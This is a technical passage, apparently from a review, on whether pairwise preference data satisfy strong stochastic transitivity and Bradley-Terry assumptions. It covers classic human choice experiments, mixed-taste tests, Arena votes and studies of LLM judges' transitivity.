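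Chang and colleagues then picked the winner using only pairwise judgments, asking about each pair in both orders. The excess fell to at most 1.4 points. On a set of images that people had rated, the pairwise winners achieved 38% of the improvement available from always picking the best-rated image, compared with 28% for winners picked from a list. So when a list and a set of pairs disagree, the list isn't necessarily closer to what people want, even though it more closely resembles choosing from a larger set. The pairwise method needed 56 questions for eight images, while the list method needed one.

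Comparable studies with human judges are hard to find for text. Many datasets collect only one of the two formats and derive the other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, experts ranked three reports at once, and the researchers derived the pairwise winners from those rankings, so the two necessarily agree. Community Alignment has no separate pairwise votes. The Oppenheimer experiment used both formats, but GPT-4 made the choices.

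A small experiment could fill part of this gap. One group of people would choose from a set of four responses, and six other groups would each choose from one of the six possible pairs. By the counting rule given earlier, this provides six independent equations, three about the pairs and three that link the pairs to the set. With a few thousand people per group, the experiment could detect changes of 10–15% in the odds. It would also use the kind of text that reward models score.

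## Strong stochastic transitivity and its tests on human choices

Pairwise votes can refute the softmax without data on choices from larger sets. The choice axiom implies the product rule, under which the rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. Real rates will rarely match the predicted rate exactly, so psychologists and economists have mostly tested weaker conditions, which only set a minimum for the rate for A over C.

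### Three strengths of transitivity

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 4, which multiply to 6, so the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 86% of the time. Three weaker conditions apply whenever the first two rates are both at least 50%:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C more often than the smaller of the two rates, here 60%, unless all three rates are equal.
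- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the two rates, here 80%.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 85% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 60% | 80% | 55% | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 60% | 80% | 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the last row the majorities form a circle, since C beats A 55% of the time. The weak condition forbids only such circles. It would allow A to beat C just 51% of the time even if A beat B and B beat C 95% of the time each. He and Natenzon argue in *Moderate Utility* that this is too lenient. To compare the weak condition with the moderate one, they count how many orders of the pairwise rates, from largest to smallest, each condition allows. The moderate condition allows four of the six orders that the weak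 one allows when there are three responses, and fewer than one in 17 when there are five.

### One score for each response

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is used to test whether each response can have a single score. Simple scalability assumes that each response has such a score and that the rate at which one response is chosen over another depends only on their two scores, rising with the first and falling with the second. The Bradley-Terry formula and a formula based on normal noise both fit this description.

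Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, show why simple scalability implies SST. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. A must therefore beat C at least as often as B does, because A scores at least as high as B, and at least as often as A beats B, because C scores no higher than B. So the rate for A over C is no smaller than either of the other two.

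Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed in 1969 that the converse also holds when we know the rate for every pair. For the equivalence to be exact, SST must also require the third rate to be strictly larger than both of the first two whenever those two exceed 50%. With this refinement, SST means that if A beats B at least half the time, A does at least as well as B against every other response. We can then rank the responses by which beats which and use their ranks as scores.

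The Bradley-Terry model therefore implies SST, but rates can satisfy SST without fitting the model. In the earlier example, A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 70% of the time and A beat C 75% of the time. These rates satisfy SST, but Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C 84% of the time. A real violation of SST is more serious than a violation of the product rule. Changing the curve that turns scores into rates might fix a violation of the product rule, but it can't fix a violation of SST, because no single list of scores puts the rates in the right order.

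SST and Bradley-Terry constrain only pairwise choices, not choices from larger sets. The reader who repeatedly discards the worst response, for instance, fits Bradley-Terry on every pair but violates IIA. The terminology can be confusing because Rieskamp and colleagues, citing Tversky and Russo, describe SST as logically equivalent to "independence from irrelevant alternatives". The equivalent condition applies to pairs and is much weaker than Luce's IIA: if A does better than B against one rival, it does better than B against every rival.

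A model with a score and random noise satisfies SST if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, because a single curve then relates the score difference to the choice rate for every pair. This result is also often overstated to cover every model with a score and random noise, but even independent noise can produce a cycle if its distribution differs between responses. Suppose A's quality on a given reading is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, all equally likely. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

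Mixed tastes can also produce a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time, even though every person is consistent. Correlated normal noise can break SST, but He and Natenzon show that it always satisfies the moderate condition as long as no two noise terms are perfectly correlated, so it can't produce a circle.

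### What sampling error does to the counts

The usual way to test these conditions is to count the triples that break them, but a triple whose true rates obey SST can still break it in the data by chance. Suppose the true rates are 60%, 60% and 69%, which fit Bradley-Terry exactly, and 40 people vote on each pair. The standard error of each observed rate is then about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 9-point gap between 60% and 69%. About a third of such triples would appear to break SST, although fewer than 1% would appear to break the weak condition. With 400 votes per pair, fewer than 1% would appear to break SST.

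When three responses are exactly tied, the observed rates differ from 50% only by chance, and they violate SST three times out of four however many people vote. A dataset with many near-ties will therefore show many violations even if every response has a single score.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, criticise the common practice of counting how often each person's choices form cycles. Different measures of intransitivity can disagree about which of two people is more intransitive. Some studies instead test whether intransitive patterns occur more often than they would if all patterns were equally likely. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of choices, of which 120 are transitive. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would be intransitive 88% of the time, yet this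 test would find no evidence against transitivity.

Passing an ordinary test isn't good evidence for transitivity either. Most tests assume that the weak condition holds and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset usually passes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that the condition fails somewhere and tests whether the data rule this out. They do so only if the data for every triple are clearly inconsistent with a violation.

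In the example with rates of 60%, 60% and 69%, the weak condition would fail most easily if the first two true rates were both 50% or less. If the observed rates matched the true ones exactly, 40 votes per pair would give a test statistic of 3.2, short of the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. Verifying even the weak condition would take about 53 votes per pair. Toyoda leaves a similar test for SST to future work.

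### The classic experiments

The best-known argument against SST involves a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper offers a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony. Under SST, the child would always have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony, because the child always chooses it over the plain bicycle, which ties with the pony. The psychologists Luce and Suppes credited the example to the statistician L. J. Savage, and He and Natenzon trace the same idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. Similarly, correcting a typo in a chatbot's brief answer would improve it without persuading anyone who wanted a long one.

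Tversky and Russo found this pattern in judgments that have a right answer. They showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and rewarded them for picking the one with the larger area. In one case, the inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% when the other had a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, and when they were paired, the inmates picked each half the time.

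The table lists this result with three others. In each row, the first rate is how often people chose the first option over the second, and the second rate is how often they chose the second over the third.

| Experiment | First over second | Second over third | Minimum for first over third under SST | Observed | Moderate condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 85% | 67% | Holds |
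| Gambles with similar chances | 59% | 72% | 72% | 51% | Fails |
| Lotteries adjusted to each person | 95% | 50% | 95% | 78% | Holds |
| Mating calls of frogs | 63% | 84% | 84% | 69% | Holds |

The gambles come from a 1992 experiment by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. One gave a 29% chance of $3, another a 5% chance of $17.50, and the third a 9% chance of $9.70, so each was worth about 87 cents on average. Mellers and Karen Biagini argued in 1994 that people focus more on how two options differ. The chances of 5% and 9% look much alike, so the difference between $17.50 and $9.70 stands out, and people choose the larger prize 72% of the time. When one option is the 29% gamble, the chances clearly differ too, and the preference is weaker.

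This triple breaks the moderate condition as well as SST, because 51% is below both of the other rates. Rieskamp and colleagues report that the result appeared with and without real money at stake. However, the percentages were converted from ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble to another, so they aren't direct counts of choices.

In the lottery experiment, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) first adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each of 21 students was about equally likely to choose either. The students then chose an improved version of the safer lottery over the original 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time, a pattern similar to the example of the bicycle with the bell. In the frog experiment, female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls, so the pattern doesn't depend on human reasoning.

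Rieskamp and colleagues call the number of studies that contradict SST "overwhelming" and list three older studies that counted violations across all triples. SST failed in 25% of triples when people chose between monetary gambles, in 26% when the prizes were cigarettes, and in 46% when people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Sampling error must account for some of the violations in such counts, but it would not produce the consistent direction seen in the examples with rectangles and adjusted lotteries. The Canadian experiment with 32 topics avoided the problem of sampling error by weighing the evidence instead of counting violations. Its results for SST were mixed.

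A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, quoted by He and Natenzon, found that weak and moderate transitivity often hold, with a few exceptions, while SST frequently fails. The most famous exceptions to the weak condition are in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which reports consistent and predictable circles under specified experimental conditions. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter and colleagues found that a mixture of transitive rankings fits the data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices. As the Condorcet example shows, the overall rates can form a circle even when everyone chooses consistently, and one person's ranking may also change between choices. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend abandoning the weak condition as a test of whether individuals have transitive preferences.

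### Mixed tastes

If people with different tastes can break SST, differences in taste may account for the violations in real data. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) tested this possibility on two existing datasets.

The snack data, which John Clithero published in 2018, come from 31 people who chose which of two snacks they would rather eat at the end of the experiment. Each person judged all 136 pairs of 17 snacks once, giving 4,216 choices and 680 triples of snacks. The image data, which Ekta Prashnani and colleagues published the same year, contain judgments of which of two distorted images looks more like an original. There were 40 originals, each with 15 distorted versions, and 40 votes on each of 4,800 pairs. Prashnani and colleagues fitted a single score to each image using the Bradley-Terry formula, as a reward model does for responses.

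Si first treated the overall rates as if they came from one typical person and counted violations of the three conditions. The test for mixed tastes then checks whether the rates could be a weighted average over people who may disagree but each satisfy simple scalability. It allows any number of types of people in any proportions and doesn't assume a particular curve relating scores to rates.

For three options, this test reduces to a simple condition:

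$$1\;\le\;p(A,B)+p(B,C)+p(C,A)\;\le\;2.$$

The upper limit is the 200% limit for a population of rankings, and the lower one is the same limit for the circle in the other direction. Both limits still hold if each person's choices vary, as long as that person satisfies SST. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. They choose A over C at least as often as B over C, so $p(B,C)+p(C,A)$ is at most 1, and adding $p(A,B)$ gives a total of at most 2. The total is also at least 1, because $p(A,B)$ and $p(B,C)$ are both at least one half.

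The limits become more complicated with more options, so Si checks by computer whether any mixture fits. For up to six options, mixtures of people who satisfy simple scalability allow exactly the same pairwise rates as populations of fixed rankings. For seven or more, the mixtures also allow pairwise rates that no population of fixed rankings can produce.

The table gives the share of triples and of sets of five that fail each condition. A set of five fails if its ten pairwise rates together are inconsistent with the condition. The columns for random rates show how often each condition would fail if every rate were drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%.

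| Condition | Snacks, triples | Images, triples | Random rates, triples | Snacks, sets of five | Images, sets of five | Random rates, sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.8% | 29.8% | 75% | 99.0% | 92.6% | nearly 100% |
| Moderate | 10.7% | 3.4% | 50% | 57.7% | 24.6% | 99.5% |
| Weak | 4.0% | 0.9% | 25% | 26.4% | 7.3% | 88.3% |
| Mixed tastes | 0% | 0.1% | 33% | 0% | 0.7% | 95.2% |

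At face value, the choice rates in both datasets fit a single score per option badly, while mixed tastes explain nearly all of them. For example, if chocolate lovers and fruit lovers disagree, KitKat can beat M&M's easily but beat Fruit Snacks only narrowly. Another triple of snacks forms a circle in which M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58% of the votes. The three rates add to 174%, which is within the limit for mixed tastes.

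Sampling error could explain this circle too. A share of 58% is 18 votes out of 31, which would be unremarkable if people were evenly divided. Sampling error could also explain the overall counts of SST violations. With 40 votes per pair, 29.8% of the image triples broke SST and 0.9% broke the weak condition, close to what chance alone would produce in the example with true rates of 60%, 60% and 69%. The true rates in the image data vary, so this comparison doesn't show how many of the violations are real, but it makes the raw count weak evidence against a single score. Si corrects for sampling error only when testing mixed tastes, and notes that no test of the same quality exists yet for the single-score model.

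To test mixed tastes, Si measured how far the observed rates were from the nearest rates that a mixture could produce, and compared that distance with what sampling error would typically cause. Si used half the image data to find sets that seemed to break the condition and the other half to test them, to avoid choosing and testing violations on the same votes. The test rejected mixed tastes at the 5% level for 1 triple out of 22,400, 13 sets of four out of 72,800 and 66 sets of five out of 174,720.

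There were very few rejections, but the test had little power. Half the data gives only about 20 votes per pair, so the three rates of a triple would have to add up to about 227% for the test to reliably distinguish their sum from the permitted 200%. Three rates between 33% and 67% can never break the condition.

Si also checked whether the mixed-tastes model fits well only because it permits almost anything. Si compared it with the weak condition, which assumes that everyone has the same preferences but lets the difficulty of comparing two options vary freely between pairs. The mixed-tastes model rules out more of the random rates than the weak condition does, 33% against 25% for triples and 95.2% against 88.3% for sets of five. It still fits more of the real data, so its better fit isn't due to greater permissiveness.

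The comparison with the moderate condition is less favourable. The test for mixed tastes rules out less of the random data than the moderate condition does. Si proves that, for up to five options, any rates that satisfy the moderate condition also fit some mixture of tastes, so in triples and sets of five, mixed tastes can't produce more violations than the moderate condition, whatever people choose. All four experiments in the earlier table also pass the test for mixed tastes, including the gambles, whose rates add up to 180%.

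A separate task in the snack experiment gives better evidence for mixed tastes. The same 31 people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Another 11 always preferred both snacks to the bar or always preferred the bar to both. Only the other five ever changed their answer about either snack. A statistical test across the snacks firmly rejected the idea that everyone's preferences ran in the same direction. Some people may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, but this would not explain why they disagreed with each other. No similar check is possible for the image data, which don't record who cast each vote.

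### Pairs that are hard to compare

The rival explanation is that people may agree about which option is better but find some pairs harder to compare than others. He and Natenzon study a model in which the pairwise rate depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the options:

$$p(A,B)=F\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{d(A,B)}\right).$$

Here $u$ is an option's value, $d$ is the distance between two options, meaning how different they are, and $F$ is an increasing function that equals 50% at zero. For a given difference in value, a greater distance moves the choice rate closer to 50%. In the rectangle experiment, the larger rectangle has the same advantage in area over both others. If $F$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, rates of 85% and 67% imply that the differently shaped rectangle is about 2.4 times as far from the larger one as the similarly shaped rectangle is.

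The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose A's value exceeds B's by 1 at a distance of 1, and B's exceeds C's by 1 at a distance of 2. The ratios of value difference to distance are 1 and 0.5. A's value exceeds C's by 2 at a distance of at most 3, so the ratio is at least 0.67, above the smaller of the other two. The same reasoning shows that the model always satisfies the moderate condition. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any pairwise rates satisfying the moderate condition fit some version of the model.

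The same kind of formula can also describe people who find every comparison easy but weight the options' features differently, as in *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023). Suppose everyone cares equally about quality, but the value people place on length varies between them according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a brief answer and a long one have equal quality and differ in length by one unit, half of people prefer each. If we then improve the brief answer's quality by 0.1, everyone prefers the new version to the old one, but only 54% prefer it to the long answer.

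These are the rates of the bicycle, the better bicycle and the pony, with no difficulty involved. The difference in length serves as the distance because it measures how much people disagree about the pair. We therefore can't tell from pairwise rates that fit the formula whether the distance represents disagreement or difficulty. He and Natenzon interpret it as disagreement for car buyers and as difficulty for the 3,744 judgments of rectangles. Even though the rectangle judgments have right answers, there could still be lasting differences between people, since some inmates might consistently have seen tall shapes as larger.

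The lotteries adjusted to each person offer a sharper test. If a student is equally likely to choose the risky lottery or the safer one, simple scalability gives both lotteries the same score for that student. The student should then choose the improved lottery over each of them equally often. If this holds for every student, it also holds on average, however much their tastes differ. The observed rates were 95% and 78%, so a mixture of people who each satisfy simple scalability can't explain the result unless the adjustment was badly wrong for many of them. The students may have found one comparison harder, or each student's attitude to risk may have varied from one choice to the next.

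Repeated choices also show that lasting differences in taste aren't the whole explanation. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people who see the same pair of gambles twice typically change their answer about 25% of the time, if the gambles have similar average payoffs but different risks. In a larger study by John Hey, 53 people made the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. They changed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions, and only one person made identical choices across the last three sessions. The snack eaters were much more consistent, so how much each explanation contributes probably depends on what people are comparing.

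Some rates would distinguish the explanations without repeated votes. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, so C beats A 40% of the time. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 220%, above the 200% limit for any mixture of people who satisfy simple scalability. A single preference order can produce these rates if A and C are very hard to compare, but the distance from A to C would have to break the triangle inequality. Si shows that if everyone agrees on the order of difficulty, one can even infer the hardest pair from such rates, and here it must be A and C. Almost no triples in the image data and none in the snack data exceeded the 200% limit.

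The distinction affects what a score means. If the 67% rate for the rectangles reflects difficulty, the difference in size is the same as when the larger rectangle won 85% of the time, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each pair alone would give the larger rectangle a lead of 0.7 at 67% and 1.7 at 85%. Si points out that mistakes in hard comparisons can matter a lot, because the options may differ greatly in value even when the rate is near 50%. If the rate instead reflects mixed tastes, the disagreement is real, and each option is better for some people.

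The explanations also differ in what they imply for larger sets. If people differ in taste but each has a consistent ranking, regularity holds and the limits on first-choice shares derived earlier apply. The model of hard comparisons describes only pairs, and Si lists an extension to larger sets as future work. The second paper by He and Natenzon extends its version of the formula to larger sets by treating choices as the result of varying weights on the features. In that version, an answer whose features lie exactly halfway between those of two others is never the first choice among the three, like the medium-length answer in the earlier example.

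## Transitivity in comparisons of AI responses and by AI judges

The studies of snacks and images had dozens of votes on every pair, but data for training reward models often have only one vote per pair. To test SST on three responses to a prompt, we need enough votes to estimate all three pairwise rates, and most preference datasets have either only two responses per prompt or too few votes per pair.

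On Arena, for example, a visitor writes a prompt, the site picks two models to answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The next visitor writes a new prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, but a typical prompt had two responses and one vote.

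Even with many votes on all three pairs, the result can mislead if different people judged different pairs. Suppose experts choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, while novices choose A over C only 60% of the time because they guess more. Together, the three rates violate SST, though each group might satisfy it on its own.

Other datasets can't contain a violation because of how their makers derived the pairs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all were inferred from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange, with a comment counted as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one. Scores put the comments in a single order, so these preferences can't form a cycle.

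Researchers often take a position on SST without such data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) assumes it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) warns that a single score may not reflect intransitive human judgments, and cites older work such as Tversky's 1969 experiments.

### Counting cycles is not testing SST

Many studies count cycles, in which A wins against B, B against C and C against A. With one vote per pair, cycles are common even when every response has a single score. Suppose the true rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84% for A over C, which fit Bradley-Terry. Three single votes then form a cycle 15% of the time. If the responses are tied, a cycle forms 25% of the time. A cycle count should therefore be compared with the number a one-score model would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies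 models' preferences among films, makes this comparison by simulating votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

Taking the majority of many votes on each pair removes most cycles that arise by chance, but looking for majority cycles tests only weak stochastic transitivity, not SST. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The share of triples that form cycles is therefore more informative than whether any cycle exists.

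There is a quick way to count them. With $n$ responses and one verdict per pair, the number of cycles is

$$\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of responses that $i$ beats. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two, so the sum counts the triples without cycles.

A judge can also violate SST without producing a cycle in any single round of comparisons. For example, it could pick one of the three orders in Condorcet's example at random before each round and follow it throughout. The cycle would appear only in the rates over many rounds. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, therefore measure contradictions within a run separately from changes between runs. They had language models rank emergency patients and homeless households by priority. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen gave the most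 similar rankings from one run to the next.

### What people's votes show

Arena has few votes per prompt, so researchers have treated each chatbot as one option and pooled votes over all prompts and visitors. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) started with 57,477 votes and kept the pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. By the counting rule given earlier, these pairs provide 43 independent tests of the product rule.

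Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that they can't. The second part made up 4.2% of the total squared size, whereas sampling error alone would produce about 2.5%. Sampling error would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time, so Bradley-Terry doesn't fit the pooled votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Xing suggests that people overlook some differences between answers, which pushes some win rates towards 50%, but notes that pooling over prompts and people could have the same effect.

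Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between related chatbots are more one-sided than the chatbots' scores imply. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B (both 2024) in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%. Relative to unrelated pairs, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts for two versions of the same chatbot, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other chatbots from the same company. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

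This resembles the rectangle experiment, where people chose the larger rectangle more reliably when the two had similar shapes. In the 2025 votes, the effect was also stronger when two chatbots worded their answers similarly.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the product rule, not SST, but we can work out what their estimate implies for SST. Suppose a new version beats the old one 65% of the time, and the old version beats an unrelated rival half the time. With the 1.37 multiplier, the new version should beat the rival only 61% of the time, but SST requires at least 65%. If the old version instead beats the rival more than about 54% of the time, SST holds. An effect of this size would therefore break SST only when the old version and the rival are nearly evenly matched.

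The estimate also depends on how we treat ties. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one chatbot, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots. Counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19.

A reward model scores responses to one prompt, so a pattern in votes pooled across prompts may not apply to it. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, which can distort the pooled rates even if the votes on each prompt fit a single score per response. Bakshi and colleagues found signs of this when they had four AI judges choose among three answers to each of 200 prompts. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the odds of the judges choosing the remaining rival over A by about 10% when the prompts were pooled. Comparing choices within each prompt gave a rise of about 3%, which could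 be due to chance.

There is little evidence on responses to the same prompt. In an older dataset of human comparisons of summaries, votes between two summaries by the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as votes between other pairs, but this effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

*TASTE* (2026) has several designers judge the same sets of AI-generated graphic designs. If they had ranked the designs at random, 21.1% of sets would have contained a majority cycle. The observed rate was at or below that figure on each of nine criteria (80 sets per criterion), and clearly lower on four. *TASTE* concludes that the designers share a weak common order and don't form factions with different tastes. The low cycle rate is good evidence against random rankings, but it doesn't rule out factions, because factions don't always produce cycles. For example, if 60% of people rank designs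 A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A, the majority preferences have no cycle.

### Seven models and four tasks

Language models can judge the same pair hundreds of times, and they now label much of the data that trains reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs. About a million of these came from a first stage that included human checks, and the rest came from a second stage with no human annotators.

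The most direct test of SST on language models is by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 14B (2024); Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 3 7B, GPT-OSS 20B and a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 (all 2025); and Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B (both 2026).

The models compared jokes by how funny they were, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. In the fourth task, they chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Each task had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly, under four wordings of the prompt and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

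Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by win total and calculated how far each triple fell short of SST. If $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the shortfall is

$$\max\big(\max(p(i,j),\,p(j,k))-p(i,k),\;0\big).$$

For rates of 60%, 80% and 70%, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. If the exact rates satisfy SST, the average shortfall over all triples is zero, but sampling error makes it positive in real data.

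To find out how large the shortfall would be by chance, they built a null model with one score per item, in which the pairwise rate depends only on the difference between two items' win totals. They fitted the best curve that never falls as this difference grows and passes through 50% at zero. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this model, with the same number of judgments per pair as the original data, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the original one.

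The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The result also held within each combination of wording and order, so pooling over prompts does not explain it.

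| Task | Average shortfall beyond the null model, in percentage points | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.1 to 5.8 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6 to 9.2 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| City populations | 0.02 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Half-lives | 1.9 to 7.7 | 1.0 to 4.5 |

The ranges are across models, and OLMo 3 7B had the largest shortfall on every task. With this many judgments, even a trivial shortfall can be statistically significant, such as Qwen 3.6 35B's 0.02-point shortfall on city populations.

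Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single score per item could explain the data, whatever the noise, but their null model doesn't quite support this. It uses win totals in place of scores, which is justified by an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. A poor approximation could partly explain the smallest shortfalls, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss this way.

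### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent orderings, much as a population contains people with different tastes. For each comparison, their mixture model picks ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry with that ordering's scores:

$$p(i,j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(r_{ik}-r_{jk})}}\right].$$

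They allow up to five orderings and summarise the weights $\pi_k$ as an effective number of orderings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k)$. This is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally.

For human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was about 2.6. The main ordering, with 59% of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives instead, and a third has the remaining 15%. These votes come from many people, so the orderings may describe groups who disagree. Chawla and colleagues report SST shortfalls only for the language models, so we can't tell from this fit how badly the human votes violate SST.

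On factual tasks, the orderings look more like persistent mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Triples that included Denver violated SST 13.8% of the time, versus 5.7% overall.

To check the mixture for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues hid all the judgments on a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

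But the mixture can't account for all the violations. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest shortfall of any model, 7.7 points, yet its fitted mixture had only one ordering. A single ordering with occasional coin flips satisfies SST exactly, so something else must have caused the shortfall. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, the other explanation discussed earlier for human choices.

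### Are AI judges mostly transitive?

Studies report very different cycle rates. Jahan and colleagues found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o (2024), 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout (2025) and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) when the models judged long answers. They took the majority of three runs at temperature 0, where a model's answers barely vary, so random sampling explains little of these rates. They excluded triples in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons, since those can't form a cycle, and this makes the rates higher than they would be over all triples.

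Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found a cycle rate that rounds to 0.0%. The six judges were two sizes each of GPT-5.4 (2026), Ministral 3 (2025) and Gemma 3 (2025). They compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Brocai and Becker presented each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were triples where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These are compatible with each text having a single score, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

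Differences in how studies handle the order of responses explain part of the disagreement. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments. A judge that always chooses the first response produces a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, whatever the responses contain.

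Averaging over both orders removes these cycles, but the averaged rates can still violate Bradley-Terry. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, and the bias is the same for every pair. For three responses with evenly spaced scores, the averaged rates could then be 60% for each neighboring pair and 72% for the best against the worst, where the product rule requires 69%. These rates satisfy SST because the averaged rate still rises with the difference in scores. A constant preference for one position therefore can't explain the SST violations that Chawla and colleagues found.

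Tests of weaker conditions are more favourable to transitivity. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten versions of Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) choose between gambles, including Tversky's. They collected 20 choices per pair and tested whether the choices met the weak condition and whether they fitted a mixture of fixed orderings. Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all of them for models tuned for chat or instructions. They did not test SST, so their results don't contradict those of Chawla and colleagues.

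In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less order in moral choices. They read the choice probabilities directly from five models, including GPT-5.2 (2025), so the probabilities had no sampling error. The weak condition held in 36 of 60 sets of choices, but only 13 fitted a mixture of fixed orderings. This counts against mixtures as a general explanation, though the test is strict. Suppose a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 97%. The order is clear, but the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 201%, just over the 200% limit for any mixture.

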